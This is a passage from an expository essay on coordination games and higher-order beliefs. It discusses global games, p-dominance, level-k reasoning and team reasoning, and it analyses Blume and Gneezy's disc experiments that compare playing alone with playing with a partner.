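In a simple case from MIT lecture slides, investing pays *θ* if both players invest and *θ* − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays 0. If both know that *θ* is 0.4, they can both invest or both stay out. Suppose instead that each has a private estimate of *θ* that is very slightly off. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out. A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that her partner's is below 0, so she expects to lose by investing and stays out too. That gives a player with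 a slightly higher estimate a reason to stay out, and the same reasoning then applies to still higher estimates.

The same reasoning leads players with progressively lower estimates to invest, starting from those with estimates above 1, who invest whatever they expect their partners to do. The two chains of reasoning meet at an estimate of 1/2. A player with that estimate thinks her partner's estimate is equally likely to be above or below hers, so her expected payoff from investing is *θ* − 1/2 = 0. Players therefore invest only when investing is risk-dominant. Two players with estimates near 0.4 both stay out, although each knows that they would both gain if both invested.

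Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, explain what these arguments have in common. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if playing her part in it is a best reply for each player whenever she assigns probability at least *p* to the others playing theirs. The *belief potential* of the players' information is, roughly, the highest level of belief at which a doubt still spreads from its source to everyone else. They prove that an equilibrium is the only one left if it is *p*-dominant for some *p* below the belief potential.

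This explains the difference between the two email examples. Playing safe is a best reply if the partner is at least 1/3 likely to play safe, and each step of the exchange produced a belief of 0.526, so playing safe spread. On the disc, black is a best reply only if the partner is at least 2/3 likely to pick black, so a belief of 0.526 is too low for the choice of black to spread.

Uncertainty about the share of recognisers is more dangerous, because non-recognisers add to the doubt at every step. Suppose each recogniser has her own slightly inaccurate impression of *p*. Those whose impression is below 1/3 pick black. A recogniser whose impression is just above 1/3 expects about half the other recognisers to have a lower one and pick black, so she picks black too. The same reasoning then applies to recognisers with slightly higher impressions, and so on up to 2/3. A recogniser whose impression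 is 2/3 expects a third of players to be non-recognisers and half of the rest to be more pessimistic than she is, which leaves exactly 1/3 who choose the distinct sector. One whose impression is 0.58 expects only 0.29 of players to choose it, so she picks black.

Above 2/3, the argument does not determine which sector recognisers choose. In the investment game, some players invest whatever their partners do, which can make others confident enough to invest. Here, no recogniser has a reason to choose the distinct sector if she expects her partner to choose black, so there are no such players to build confidence. Recognisers who all think that *p* is 0.9 could therefore still choose black.

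All this depends on recognisers having private impressions of *p* and little shared evidence. In the slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list a then-recent criticism that public information, such as market prices, can bring back several equilibria. Similarly, if an experimenter announced the share of recognisers to all of them, the distinct sector of the disc would again be an equilibrium at 0.58.

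### The limit that shared starting beliefs impose

Another question is how often doubts can stop coordination when nearly everyone has recognised the distinct sector. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, answer a similar question about doubts over payoffs. They assume a *common prior*, which means players start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have since received different information.

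Let *P* be the probability that both players are recognisers, and take a threshold *p* below 1/2. For two players, Kajii and Morris show that their both being recognisers is common *p*-belief with probability at least

1 − (1 − *P*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*).

At the disc's threshold of 1/3, the last factor is 2. So if 95 per cent of pairs consist of two recognisers, common 1/3-belief holds in at least 90 per cent of pairs. Doubts can at most double the direct damage from non-recognisers. The factor rises to 3 at a threshold of 0.4 and to 5.5 at 0.45. At thresholds of 1/2 or more, there is no limit on the damage, and a fact can be almost certain without ever being common *p*-belief.

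With 58 per cent recognisers and random pairing, only 34 per cent of pairs consist of two recognisers, and the formula gives a negative number. The formula is informative only when the share of recognisers exceeds about 71 per cent. But Kajii and Morris's limit allows for the worst possible pattern of information. If recognisers know only the overall share, each assigns probability 0.58 to her partner being a recogniser. All recognisers then form a circle of the kind described earlier, and common 1/3-belief holds whenever two of them meet.

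Without a common prior, the limit disappears. Kajii and Morris give an example in which the possible situations stand in a row, with trouble at one end. Wherever the players are, she is nearly certain that the true situation is the one in which he suspects trouble one step closer, and he is nearly certain of the same about her. They can both hold such strong beliefs all along the row only because they started from different probabilities. The belief at each step is close to 1, well above the 2/3 that black needs to spread on the disc.

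Oyama and Tercieux (2009), in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, prove that, in almost all games, an equilibrium withstands small doubts without a common prior only if it is the sole *rationalisable* outcome. An outcome is rationalisable if players could reach it while being rational, believing each other rational, and so on. A coordination game has several such outcomes, so none of its equilibria withstands such doubts, even if players very probably know the payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on for any finite number of levels. However, the players' starting beliefs must differ a great deal before doubts can lead them to an equilibrium that isn't risk-dominant.

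A common prior is hard to defend when the doubt is about recognition. Two recognisers looking at the same disc may disagree about how observant other people are, even if neither has private information. Blume and Gneezy's solution allows for such disagreement. The factor of 2 is therefore least secure for doubts about recognition, although ordinary disagreement may be much milder than in the example where everyone is nearly certain of trouble one step away.

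### Doubts too distant to measure

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007, in a result summarised by Oyama and Tercieux, that any rationalisable outcome of a game with commonly known payoffs can be made the only rationalisable outcome by changing the players' beliefs. The new beliefs can match the original ones as closely as you like through any finite number of levels. They differ at higher levels, where someone considers it possible that a player's payoffs make one action best whatever the others do. An experimenter who measured the first ten levels perfectly could therefore not rule out either outcome of a coordination game.

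The disc example shows how a doubt many levels up could stop coordination. Suppose she is certain that he is a recogniser, certain that he is certain that she is one, and so on for twenty levels. The player imagined at the next level is certain that his partner has missed the distinct sector, so he picks black. Anyone who is certain of facing him also picks black, and the same reasoning applies at each level back to her, so she picks black too.

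However, each person in the chain must be more than 2/3 sure that the partner is the next pessimist. If they are only 60 per cent sure, and expect any other partner to choose the distinct sector, they should choose it too. Doubts about recognition can make black the only reasonable choice, but they can't do the same for the distinct sector. That would take some doubt about payoffs, such as a suspicion that the partner will win a prize for choosing the distinct sector whatever the other person chooses.

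A common prior doesn't remove this problem. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that players who start from different probabilities, but agree on what is possible, can have the same beliefs as players with a common prior, up to any finite level. Kajii and Morris's result is compatible with this because it limits how often troublesome beliefs occur, while Weinstein and Yildiz's result concerns what players would do when they hold them.

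Külpmann and Khantadze derive predictions for the disc from four of these models. Two predict success and do not allow for failures caused by beliefs. The other two allow for such failures and predict that recognisers will pick black. The last column of the table shows what follows from the disc's threshold of 1/3 when 58 per cent of players are recognisers.

| Model | Külpmann and Khantadze's prediction | Failures they say it allows | What the disc's threshold implies |
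|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of the share of recognisers | Distinct sector | None | Distinct sector or black; the distinct sector if recognisers pick the better equilibrium |
| Common *p*-belief | Distinct sector | None | The same, if *p* is at least 1/3 |
| Global games | Black | First-order and higher-order | Black, if recognisers have slightly different private impressions of the share |
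| Almost common knowledge, as in the email game | Black | Higher-order only | Distinct sector or black; missing messages do not force black |

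## Why people may disregard higher-order doubts

After fifty messages in the email game, the argument for playing safe has dozens of steps, and few people would work through them all. A recogniser on the disc who stops after a step or two cannot act on a doubt that takes more steps to reach. Or she may never form the doubt, because she assumes that everyone sees what she sees. She may also choose without predicting what her partner will do. There are theories for each of these possibilities, and they differ on which doubts can still stop her.

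### Stopping after a few steps

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that players who had exchanged many messages would try to outguess each other. He suspected that his result looks paradoxical because people do not reason by mathematical induction. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) builds a model on this suspicion. Each player's level limits how many steps of reasoning she can carry out. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule without thinking about anyone else. Players at higher levels believe that their partner's level is lower than their own, and choose the best reply given that belief.

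In Strzalecki's version of the email game, two generals decide whether to attack an enemy who may be strong or weak. If both attack a weak enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2, and one who holds back gets 0. Against a weak enemy, a general should therefore attack only if the other is at least 2/3 likely to attack. Only one general learns the enemy's strength. If the enemy is weak, their computers exchange messages as before. Suppose that level-0 generals always attack and that every other general expects the partner to be exactly one level lower.

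1. At level one, she expects him to attack, so she attacks whenever the enemy is weak. He attacks if he has received a message. If he hasn't, the enemy is probably strong, so he holds back.
2. At level two, if she has received no confirmation, she thinks there is a 0.474 chance that her message arrived. He attacks only if it did, so she holds back.
3. At level two, if she has received a confirmation, she knows that her message arrived, so she attacks.

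Rubinstein's argument would go on from here, but at level two she never gets any further.

Generals at higher levels need more messages before they attack. At level ten, she attacks only if her computer has sent at least six. But Strzalecki shows that the same number of messages can be enough for generals at every level if they think their partners may well be far below them. In step 2, for example, she would attack after all if she thought he was at least 37 per cent likely to be at level 0. The result still holds if some generals can reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the total and know that they do. Her belief about how far he reasons therefore matters more than how far she can reason. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, devise a test of whether inability explains such limits at all.

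The same method shows how deep in a player's chain of beliefs a doubt can be and still affect her choice on the disc. Suppose that level-0 recognisers choose the distinct sector, non-recognisers choose black, and recognisers at higher levels expect a partner one level below them. Suppose also that one belief in a recogniser's chain puts the chance that the other player is a recogniser at only 0.2, and that all the beliefs before it put that chance at 0.8.

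| The doubt | Her choice at level one | At level two | At level three |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts that he is a recogniser | Black | Black | Black |
| She thinks he doubts that she is | Distinct sector | Black | Black |
| She thinks he thinks she doubts that he is | Distinct sector | Distinct sector | Black |

A level-two recogniser can still fail to coordinate because she doubts that the other player recognises the best action, which is a first-order failure. She can also fail because she thinks he takes her for a non-recogniser, which is the higher-order failure that Külpmann and Khantadze describe. Doubts of any higher order do not affect her.

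Limited depth also reverses the prediction for recognisers with slightly different impressions of how common recognisers are. With unlimited reasoning, a recogniser whose impression is 0.58 picks black. But if two players' impressions never differ by more than 0.02, each step of reasoning can raise the cutoff for choosing the distinct sector by at most 0.02, so the cutoff needs more than a dozen steps to climb from 1/3 to 0.58. A level-two recogniser with that impression therefore chooses the distinct sector. In *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, Kneeland (2016) studies similar games in which players decide whether to join an attack, such as a run on a currency. She finds that limited depth predicts the main experimental results, whereas equilibrium theory mispredicts how public and private information help people coordinate.

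A player with common 1/3-belief is confident enough at every level, whereas the level-two recogniser may have serious doubts, or no opinion at all, from the third level upwards and still choose the distinct sector. Participants in Bolander and colleagues' study similarly treated a few levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge. If an experimenter changed only people's fourth-level beliefs and many recognisers switched to black, that would be evidence against shallow reasoning.

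The evidence hardest to reconcile with limited depth of reasoning comes from repeated play. Strzalecki cites an email-game experiment that Colin Camerer described in 2003. In the early rounds, nobody who had seen six or more messages held back. As people kept playing, they wanted more and more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed and coordination broke down. Strzalecki replies that limited depth matters most in new games, and that these players may have revised their opinions of each other or had more time to think. That is a fair defence for a disc that people see a few times without feedback, but a weaker one for a game they play every day.

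If players reason only to a limited depth, the case for black is weaker, but this alone gives them no reason to choose the distinct sector. Weinstein and Yildiz's result, that a doubt at a high order can leave only one reasonable action, assumes that players reason without limit and commonly believe this of each other. *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2013) challenges the result by relaxing that assumption. Jiménez Gómez's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Cognitive foundations of strategic behavior*, finds that after enough messages, both attacking and holding back are reasonable for players of limited depth. In Strzalecki's model, the generals attack only because the level-0 general does, and if he always held back, so would all the others.

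### Replying to an unreflective partner

Level-k models depend heavily on how level-0 players choose. In the simplest version, level-1 players choose the best response to level-0 players, level-2 players choose the best response to level-1 players, and so on. If level-0 players pick one of the disc's five sectors at random, each sector has a one-in-five chance of winning, and no player at any level has a reason to prefer one.

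Bacharach and Stahl avoid this by having level-0 players choose at random among the descriptions they use instead of among the objects. Blume and Gneezy work out that, on the disc, a level-0 non-recogniser is equally likely to pick black or white, while a level-0 recogniser is equally likely to pick black, the distinct sector or one of the other two white sectors.

A level-one recogniser doesn't know which kind of level-0 partner she has. If he is a recogniser with probability *r*, choosing the distinct sector wins with probability *r*/3 + (1 − *r*)/6, because a non-recogniser who picks white hits it a third of the time. Choosing black wins with probability *r*/6 + (1 − *r*)/4. The two are equal at *r* = 1/3, the same threshold as before. At *r* = 0.58, the probabilities are 0.26 for the distinct sector and 0.20 for black, so she chooses the distinct sector.

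A level-one player can have only first-order doubts, since she thinks her partner is at level 0 and so has no beliefs about her. Higher-order doubt begins with a level-two player, who thinks her partner is at level 0 or level one. Suppose she thinks he is 80 per cent likely to be a recogniser, but expects level-one recognisers to be too pessimistic to choose the distinct sector. She should then choose it only if she thinks he is more than 81 per cent likely to be at level 0. An unreflective partner reassures her much less than he reassures the general, because even a level-0 recogniser chooses the distinct sector only a third of the time.

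Players with common 1/3-belief can settle on the distinct sector because each expects the other to choose it deliberately, whereas a level-one recogniser chooses it as the best bet against someone who is hardly thinking. An experimenter could test the second explanation by asking people to pick any sector, with no prize for matching. If they overwhelmingly picked black, and recognisers who knew this still chose the distinct sector when trying to match, those recognisers would not be replying to unreflective partners. Blume and Gneezy note that level-k theory explains choices of the other two white sectors more easily than variable frame theory does, so such choices would favour it. Their absence would not refute it, because level-one players may only be imagining level-zero partners.

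Critics object that researchers can tailor level 0 to fit their results. In 2014, Shaun Hargreaves Heap and colleagues compared coordination games, hide-and-seek games and games in which players try not to match, using the same options in each. A level-k model could not explain behaviour in all three with a single assumption about which options stand out. Bacharach and Stahl's rule leaves less room for tailoring because a player's descriptions fully determine what she does at level 0, though researchers still have to find out what those descriptions are.

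### Assuming that others see it too

Having seen the distinct sector herself, a recogniser may also fail to consider that her partner could have missed it. Blume and Gneezy suggest that she may suffer from the *curse of knowledge*, a bias that Camerer and colleagues described in 1989. Blume and Gneezy relate it to hindsight bias, which leads people to overestimate how predictable past events were.

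If a player projects her whole state of mind on to her partner, she has no doubts of any order. She has seen the distinct sector and assumes that he has too, so she also assumes that he believes the same about her. If she projects only what she sees, she can still have a second-order doubt. She may be sure that he has spotted the sector but wonder whether he thinks she has.

With full projection, she chooses the distinct sector however rare recognisers are. This works well if they are common. If only a quarter of players are recognisers and they all choose the distinct sector, she wins with probability 0.25, but she would have won with probability 0.375 by choosing black.

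Two recognisers who both project fully have common 1/3-belief, so projection can explain such confidence. However, if an experimenter told a recogniser that only one player in five finds the distinct sector, she should switch to black, whereas a recogniser who projects fully would not.

Blume and Gneezy's second disc suggests another test of projection. Its two black sectors are adjacent, and the distinct sector is the white one opposite them, which they expected to be harder to spot. Someone who has spotted it and is projecting should be as confident that her partner has spotted it as she would be on the easier disc. If recognisers are less confident in their partners on the harder disc, or choose the distinct sector when playing against themselves but a black one when playing with a partner, full projection cannot be right.

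A player who has just struggled to find the distinct sector also seems unlikely to think nobody could miss it. Partial projection could still be enough. If she puts the chance that others find the sector at 0.25 after the struggle, and projection raises this to 0.4, she is past the threshold. But partial projection looks very much like ordinary optimism.

### Asking what we should do

Vincent Crawford responded to Hargreaves Heap and colleagues by arguing that level-k models should not be applied to coordination games, because such games belong to the theory of *team reasoning*. Sugden, Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold helped develop this theory. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, explain that a team reasoner asks "What should we do?" She looks for a rule that would succeed if everyone followed it, and follows it, expecting the others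 to do the same. On the disc, two recognisers who reason this way choose the distinct sector.

But a recogniser may not reason as a member of a team. Bacharach allowed for this by having team reasoners look for the best plan when some people may not take part. Let *t* be the share of recognisers who reason as a team, and suppose everyone else picks black. By the comparison Blume and Gneezy's recognisers make, the distinct sector is the better plan only if *r* × *t* is at least 1/2. At *r* = 0.58, at least about 86 per cent of recognisers must be team reasoners.

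A first-order doubt about how he reasons can therefore stop her even if she is sure what he has seen. If team reasoners disagree about *t*, higher-order doubts also return, because each must consider which plan the others have reached. Neither kind of doubt matters if the remaining recognisers choose the distinct sector for their own reasons, as a confident level-one recogniser does.

Team reasoners can be more cautious than players with common 1/3-belief, since they pick black whenever *r* × *t* is below 1/2. It would count against team reasoning if recognisers avoided the distinct sector even when confident that their partners had seen it and were reasoning as a team.

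Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, describe team reasoning as a departure from individualistic choice theory and weigh it against a more conventional explanation of focal points. Team reasoning can give players a reason to choose an obviously best outcome, which orthodox game theory fails to do, as Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2013) point out. However, Colman and colleagues also find team reasoning and its main rivals theoretically problematic.

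To study how people reason, van Elten and Penczynski had 142 students play eight coordination games in teams of two. Each student wrote a message to persuade a teammate, and research assistants classified the reasoning. Team reasoning was frequent when both sides earned the same from a match, as on the disc. When they earned different amounts, level-k reasoning often led to mismatches. The two kinds of reasoning can be hard to separate. One student proposed an option because it was distinct and the other side might therefore choose it too, and the assistants classified the message as both.

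In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) found that people often pass over a distinct option when better-known ones are available. They offered students in San Diego $5 for matching a partner's choice from three names. When the names were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the only city. Only 22 per cent chose it when Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the other two names, although 80 per cent of another group picked Tianjin from that same list when asked which option was different.

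This counts against the idea that people generally reason as a team, but it doesn't explain why they avoided Tianjin. Only the second group was told to look for a difference, so some of the first group may not have noticed it. Others may have noticed it but doubted their partners. That doubt would have been justified, because players who chose Washington matched about 40 per cent of the other players, while those who chose Tianjin matched about 22 per cent.

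## Experiments that compare playing with a partner and playing with oneself

A student who doesn't notice the only city in a list may make the same choice as one who notices it but doubts that her partner will. An experimenter who wants to study doubt therefore needs to measure separately what each student has noticed.

Bacharach and Bernasconi tested variable frame theory without asking people to play alone. Their objects varied in size, shape and colour. The theory predicted a trade-off like the one in Bacharach's example of the wooden blocks. Players who can only pick at random from a group of similar objects are more likely to match if the group is smaller, but a partner may not have noticed what sets that group apart. The experiment confirmed this trade-off and most of the theory's other claims. Bacharach and Stahl describe the support for the general approach as considerable, but the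 evidence for its assumptions about rationality as mixed.

In an earlier experiment, Blume and Gneezy had used a disc with nine sectors, two of them marked, on which one sector was again unique. Nobody chose it. Perhaps nobody had found it, or perhaps some people had found it but doubted that their partners would. To find out which, Blume and Gneezy asked people to play the five-sector game with themselves.

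### Playing without a partner

The first experiments took place at the Technion, a university in Israel. A participant playing alone, who knew the procedure in advance, chose a sector of the disc. The experimenter marked it with a hidden sticker, turned the disc at random and asked her to choose again. If she chose the same sector both times, she won 20 shekels, then worth about $5.

A recogniser playing alone is certain to win if she chooses the distinct sector both times, so she has no reason to pick black. She does not have to wonder whether a partner has noticed the distinct sector, whether he thinks she has, or whether he will pick black for some other reason. A player who picks black when playing alone has probably not noticed the distinct sector.

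This measure can mistakenly count someone as a recogniser, because a person who picks a white sector at random has a one-in-three chance of choosing the distinct one. But a person picking at random would probably miss it on the second try. On the easier disc, where the distinct sector lies between the two black ones, everyone who chose it on the first try when playing alone chose it again on the second, so luck can explain few of these choices.

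Blume and Gneezy expected doubt to make people choose the distinct sector less often with a partner than alone.

### Fewer people choose the distinct sector with a partner

The main comparison uses different people for the two tasks. Blume and Gneezy report that 17 of 30 people playing alone chose the distinct sector on their first try, compared with 11 of 30 playing with a partner. They give a *p*-value of 0.06, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the task had no effect.

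However, the raw data in the appendix list 18 people who chose it alone. The *p*-value of 0.06 fits 18, whereas 17 would give about 0.10. So the 17 is probably a mistake, although the comparison between the two discs seems to use it too.

Blume and Gneezy obtain a much smaller *p*-value, 0.00045, by adding 80 people from another session who played with a partner, 18 of whom chose the distinct sector. But those 80 played at the University of California, San Diego, whereas everyone who played alone did so at the Technion, and the two groups may have differed in how easily they spotted the sector. It is fairer to add a second Technion session, in which 12 of 30 people chose the distinct sector in their first round with a partner. This brings the Technion total with a partner to 23 of 60. Comparing that with the 18 of 30 who chose the sector when playing alone gives a *p*-value of about 0.04,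 which is moderate evidence of a difference.

The table gives first choices at the Technion, counted from the raw data. The harder disc is the one with adjacent black sectors.

| First task | People | Distinct sector | Black | Another white sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier disc, alone | 30 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Easier disc, with a partner | 60 | 23 | 24 | 13 |
| Harder disc, alone | 30 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
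| Harder disc, with a partner | 30 | 4 | 18 | 8 |

On the easier disc, 40 per cent of people picked black when playing with a partner, but only 13 per cent did so alone. This is what we would expect if some people who recognise the distinct sector pick black only because they are unsure what a partner will do. The theory also predicts that people who miss the distinct sector will pick black, but eight of the 12 who missed it when playing alone chose one of the other white sectors, which fits level-k theory better.

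On the harder disc, 8 of 30 people chose the distinct sector alone and 4 of 30 chose it with a partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.167). Difficulty had a clearer effect, as fewer people chose the distinct sector on the harder disc than on the easier one, both alone (*p* = 0.018) and with a partner (*p* = 0.036). Recognisers may have trusted their partners less when the sector was harder to find. But choices with a partner could also have fallen just because fewer people found the sector, without anyone doubting their partner.

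### Measuring recognition changes it

After playing alone on the easier disc, the same 30 people played once with a partner, and 24 of them chose the distinct sector, compared with 11 of the 30 who had started with a partner (*p* < 0.001). Nobody had learned whether their earlier choices matched, so they were not responding to success or failure.

The individual records suggest that playing alone had helped people find the sector. Of the 18 who had chosen it on their first try when playing alone, 17 chose it again with a partner and one switched to black. The other seven had missed it on their first try, and six of them had also missed it on their second. On the harder disc, 10 of 30 people chose the distinct sector with a partner after playing alone, compared with 4 of 30 who started with a partner (*p* = 0.063).

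Blume and Gneezy call this an "uncertainty principle" because testing whether a player has recognised the distinct sector may change the answer. They suggest that playing both roles makes people consider how the disc looks to whoever chooses next, which leads some of them to the distinct sector.

It is therefore hard to count doubters by following the same people from one task to the other. Across both discs, 26 people chose the distinct sector on their first try alone, and only two of them picked black when they then played with a partner. This count may understate how often doubt changes people's choices, because playing alone first may have removed the doubt. A player who assumed that her partner had also just practised alone had good reason to trust him more than at the start.

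Comparing different people avoids this problem but not a related one. Someone about to play alone knows she will have to find her sector again on a rotated disc, so she may look harder for one she can identify. Part of the gap between 18 of 30 alone and 23 of 60 with a partner could then come from better recognition rather than the absence of doubt.

The second Technion session reversed the order. Its 30 participants played two rounds with a partner and then played alone. When playing alone, 16 chose the distinct sector on the first try and 14 on the second. Blume and Gneezy find it puzzling that starting with a partner seemed to make people worse at the solo task, and suggest that some became locked into a poor strategy. But chance could explain the difference on the first try, when 18 of the people who started alone chose the distinct sector, compared with 16 in this session.

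Some individual records in this session are better evidence that players doubted their partners would recognise the distinct sector. Three people chose that sector in their first round with a partner, switched to black in the second, and then chose the distinct sector both times alone. They had very probably recognised it before they picked black. Three others picked black in both rounds with a partner and the distinct sector both times alone, but they may have recognised it only when they began to play alone. Even a switch to black in the second round may not reflect a change of belief, because the two rounds paid separately and a cautious player could choose a different sector in each to reduce the risk of winning nothing.

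Asking players what others have noticed can also change their choices. *The Doors of Perception* (Charness and Sontuoso, 2019) reports an experiment in which pairs of players saw the same three coloured shapes and earned $1.25 each if they chose the same one. Before choosing, one group of 54 people estimated how likely others were to have noticed the objects' colours, shapes and order, while another 54 made no estimates. Those who made the estimates chose the object with the unique colour significantly less often. Charness and Sontuoso think the questions drew attention to features these players had overlooked. The questions may also have changed what the players expected of their partners, since each feature gave a partner another possible reason for choosing an object.

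An experimenter can avoid influencing the players by measuring recognition in a separate group. Gneezy and Rottenstreich did this with pictures of three women and one man. When all four were celebrities, 82 per cent of the people looking for the odd one out chose the man, but only 35 per cent of those trying to match a partner did. With four unknown faces, the figures were 87 and 57 per cent. The man was about equally easy to find in both sets, but players used him to coordinate much less often among celebrities. However, telling people to look for a difference directs their attention to it, so they may find more in this task than they would notice while playing.

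### Was the pessimism mistaken?

A recogniser who chooses black may be making the better choice, depending on what her possible partners choose. The raw data can be used to calculate how each choice would have done. The distinct sector wins as often as partners choose it, and black wins half as often as partners choose black.

| Players and disc | Chance of winning with the distinct sector | Chance of winning with black |
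|---|---|---|
| Technion, easier disc, first session | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Technion, easier disc, second session | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| San Diego, easier disc | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Technion, harder disc | 0.13 | 0.30 |

In the first round with a partner, on the easier disc at the Technion, the distinct sector did about twice as well as black, so recognisers who picked black were too pessimistic. If 60 per cent of these 60 players recognised the distinct sector, as in the group that played alone, about 36 were recognisers. Only 23 players chose it, so roughly 13 recognisers did not choose it. If all 36 had chosen it, each would have won about 60 per cent of the time.

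The advantage almost disappeared in the second round. Across both sessions, the distinct sector would have won with probability 0.30 and black with probability 0.28. Eight of the 23 people who had chosen the distinct sector switched to black without any new information about their partners, so a recogniser who expected others to lose confidence would have been right.

In San Diego, black was the better choice from the start. But players can correctly predict what others will choose and still be mistaken about what those others have seen. The San Diego players were not also asked to play alone, which would have measured how many recognised the distinct sector. If only a quarter had seen it, most players chose black because they had missed it. If 60 per cent had seen it, many of those who did must have decided against choosing it. Each of them would have been right to expect black from a partner,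 even though they could all have done better by choosing the distinct sector together.

On the harder disc, only 8 of 30 people chose the distinct sector when playing alone, so a recogniser who thought that few partners had seen it was probably right. If a similar share of partners had recognised it and all of them had chosen it, choosing it would have won 27 per cent of the time. If the other 22 had all picked black, as the theory predicts, choosing black would have won 37 per cent of the time. But eight of the 30 people who actually played with a partner chose another white sector. If eight had still done so and only 14 had picked black, choosing black would have won 23 per cent of the time. More trust among recognisers might therefore have made the distinct sector the slightly better choice. Among people who had already played alone, 10 of 30 chose the distinct sector with a partner and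 13 picked black. The distinct sector was then the better choice, with a 33 per cent chance of winning compared with 22 per cent for black.

Feedback might not correct excessive pessimism. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rottenstreich, people tried for seven rounds to match on one of three film stars, two women and a man, and after each round they learned how many players had chosen each star. The median share of matches rose from 37 to 85 per cent, but the share of people choosing the man, the odd one out, fell from 22 to 13 per cent as players learned to follow the most common choice. With the disc, if most players began by choosing black, the rest might learn to choose it too, and players would still fail to match half the time.

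### Giving up money to show what you have seen

Blume and Gneezy also asked whether a recogniser would try to show her partner that she had seen the distinct sector. In standard game theory, *forward induction* means inferring what a player intends to do next from what she has already given up. In *cognitive forward induction*, the partner also infers what she has noticed.

In the first test, 100 people at the Technion chose between the five-sector disc and a rectangle with two white sectors. Each person then played with someone who had made the same choice. Two people who pick a sector of the rectangle at random match half the time, and two people who pick black on the disc can match half the time at best. The disc is therefore worth choosing only for someone who hopes to match on the distinct sector. Only 34 people chose the disc, but 27 of them then chose the distinct sector.

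That is 79 per cent, far more than when everyone had to play on the disc. But this could have happened without signalling, if recognisers who already trusted their partners chose the disc and everyone else chose the rectangle. The 27 people were only 27 per cent of the whole group, compared with the 38 per cent who chose the distinct sector in the ordinary partner sessions at the Technion.

In the next test, in San Diego, one member of each pair, the chooser, could take $6 for each of them or have them both play on the disc. A match on the disc paid each of them $10. If both picked black, they would earn $5 each on average, so a chooser who saw nothing better than black should have taken the $6.

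A recogniser should give up the $6 only if she thinks her partner is at least 60 per cent likely to choose the distinct sector. The threshold is only one third when she has to play on the disc anyway. Suppose she thinks he is 80 per cent likely to have recognised the sector, but expects only half of recognisers to choose it knowing nothing about her. She then thinks he is 40 per cent likely to choose it, so she takes the $6. If she thinks her decision to play would persuade nine in ten recognisers to choose it, the probability rises to 72 per cent and she should play.

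The signal requires different beliefs from the two players. When he learns that his partner gave up $6, he needs to conclude that she has seen the distinct sector and intends to choose it. He can do this without considering what she thinks he believes, as long as he trusts her not to give up $6 for a $5 prospect. He therefore needs a first-order belief about recognition and a belief that she is sensible. She needs a second-order belief that he will believe she is a recogniser. Successful signalling can therefore settle a higher-order doubt, but only if she trusts him to understand the signal.

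To test this, Blume and Gneezy ran one session in which both players knew about the choice and another in which the partners did not. In the second session, choosers knew that their partners would not learn of it. All the partners chose a sector, including those whose chooser took the $6.

| | Partners knew about the choice | Partners did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers who gave up the $6 | 41 of 77 | 34 of 80 |
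| Of these, chose the distinct sector | 24 | 12 |
| Of these, picked black | 15 | 22 |
| Of these, chose another white sector | 2 | 0 |
| Partners who chose the distinct sector | 45 of 77 | 18 of 80 |

Among partners, 58 per cent of those who knew about the choice chose the distinct sector, against 22.5 per cent of those who did not. Among choosers who gave up the $6, 59 per cent chose the distinct sector when partners knew and 35 per cent when they did not (*p* = 0.038). This difference does not come only from who decided to play, because the share of all choosers who gave up the money and chose the distinct sector was also higher when partners knew (31 per cent against 15 per cent). More choosers gave up the $6 when partners knew, as the theory also predicts, but that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.117).

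The choosers provide the better evidence of higher-order beliefs, because they all saw the same disc and had the same $6 on offer, and only their partners' knowledge differed between the sessions. If choosers had ignored what their partners would learn, they should have behaved similarly in both sessions. But each condition had only one session, so some of the difference may come from who attended.

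### Other explanations for the signalling results

The information may have given the partners a hint. A person who hears that someone might give up $6 to play on the disc may wonder why the disc is worth more, look again and find the distinct sector. Blume and Gneezy suggest that partners may have had such an "aha" moment, which would also explain why only one of the 77 informed partners chose another white sector. If so, the information would have helped partners recognise the distinct sector, rather than reassuring people who had already recognised it.

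Choosers may have anticipated this. Suppose a chooser thinks that an uninformed partner has a 50 per cent chance of finding the sector, that an informed one has an 80 per cent chance, and that 80 per cent of partners who find it will choose it in either case. Informing her partner then raises her estimate that he will choose it from 0.4 to 0.64, which is enough to justify giving up the $6. The increase comes entirely from her greater confidence that he will find the sector, so she can reach this estimate without considering what he will believe about her.

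An experimenter could separate the hint from the signal by telling partners about the $6 but letting a coin decide whether each pair plays. The partners would still have a reason to look at the disc again, but they could infer nothing about the other player from the coin. If they chose the distinct sector as often as before, the hint would be enough to explain their behaviour.

Earlier experiments by Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson, which Blume and Gneezy cite, also cast doubt on the partners' reasoning. People who had to respond to another player's decision took relatively little notice of what that player had given up. A partner who ignores the $6 cannot use it to infer what the chooser has seen.

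The choosers who gave up the $6 and then picked black are a more serious difficulty. There were 15 of them when partners knew and 22 when partners did not, about half of the 75 choosers who decided to play. Black could earn them at most $5 on average, even if every partner picked it. A chooser who wanted to earn as much as possible on average would therefore not give up a sure $6 to pick black, whatever they believed about their partner.

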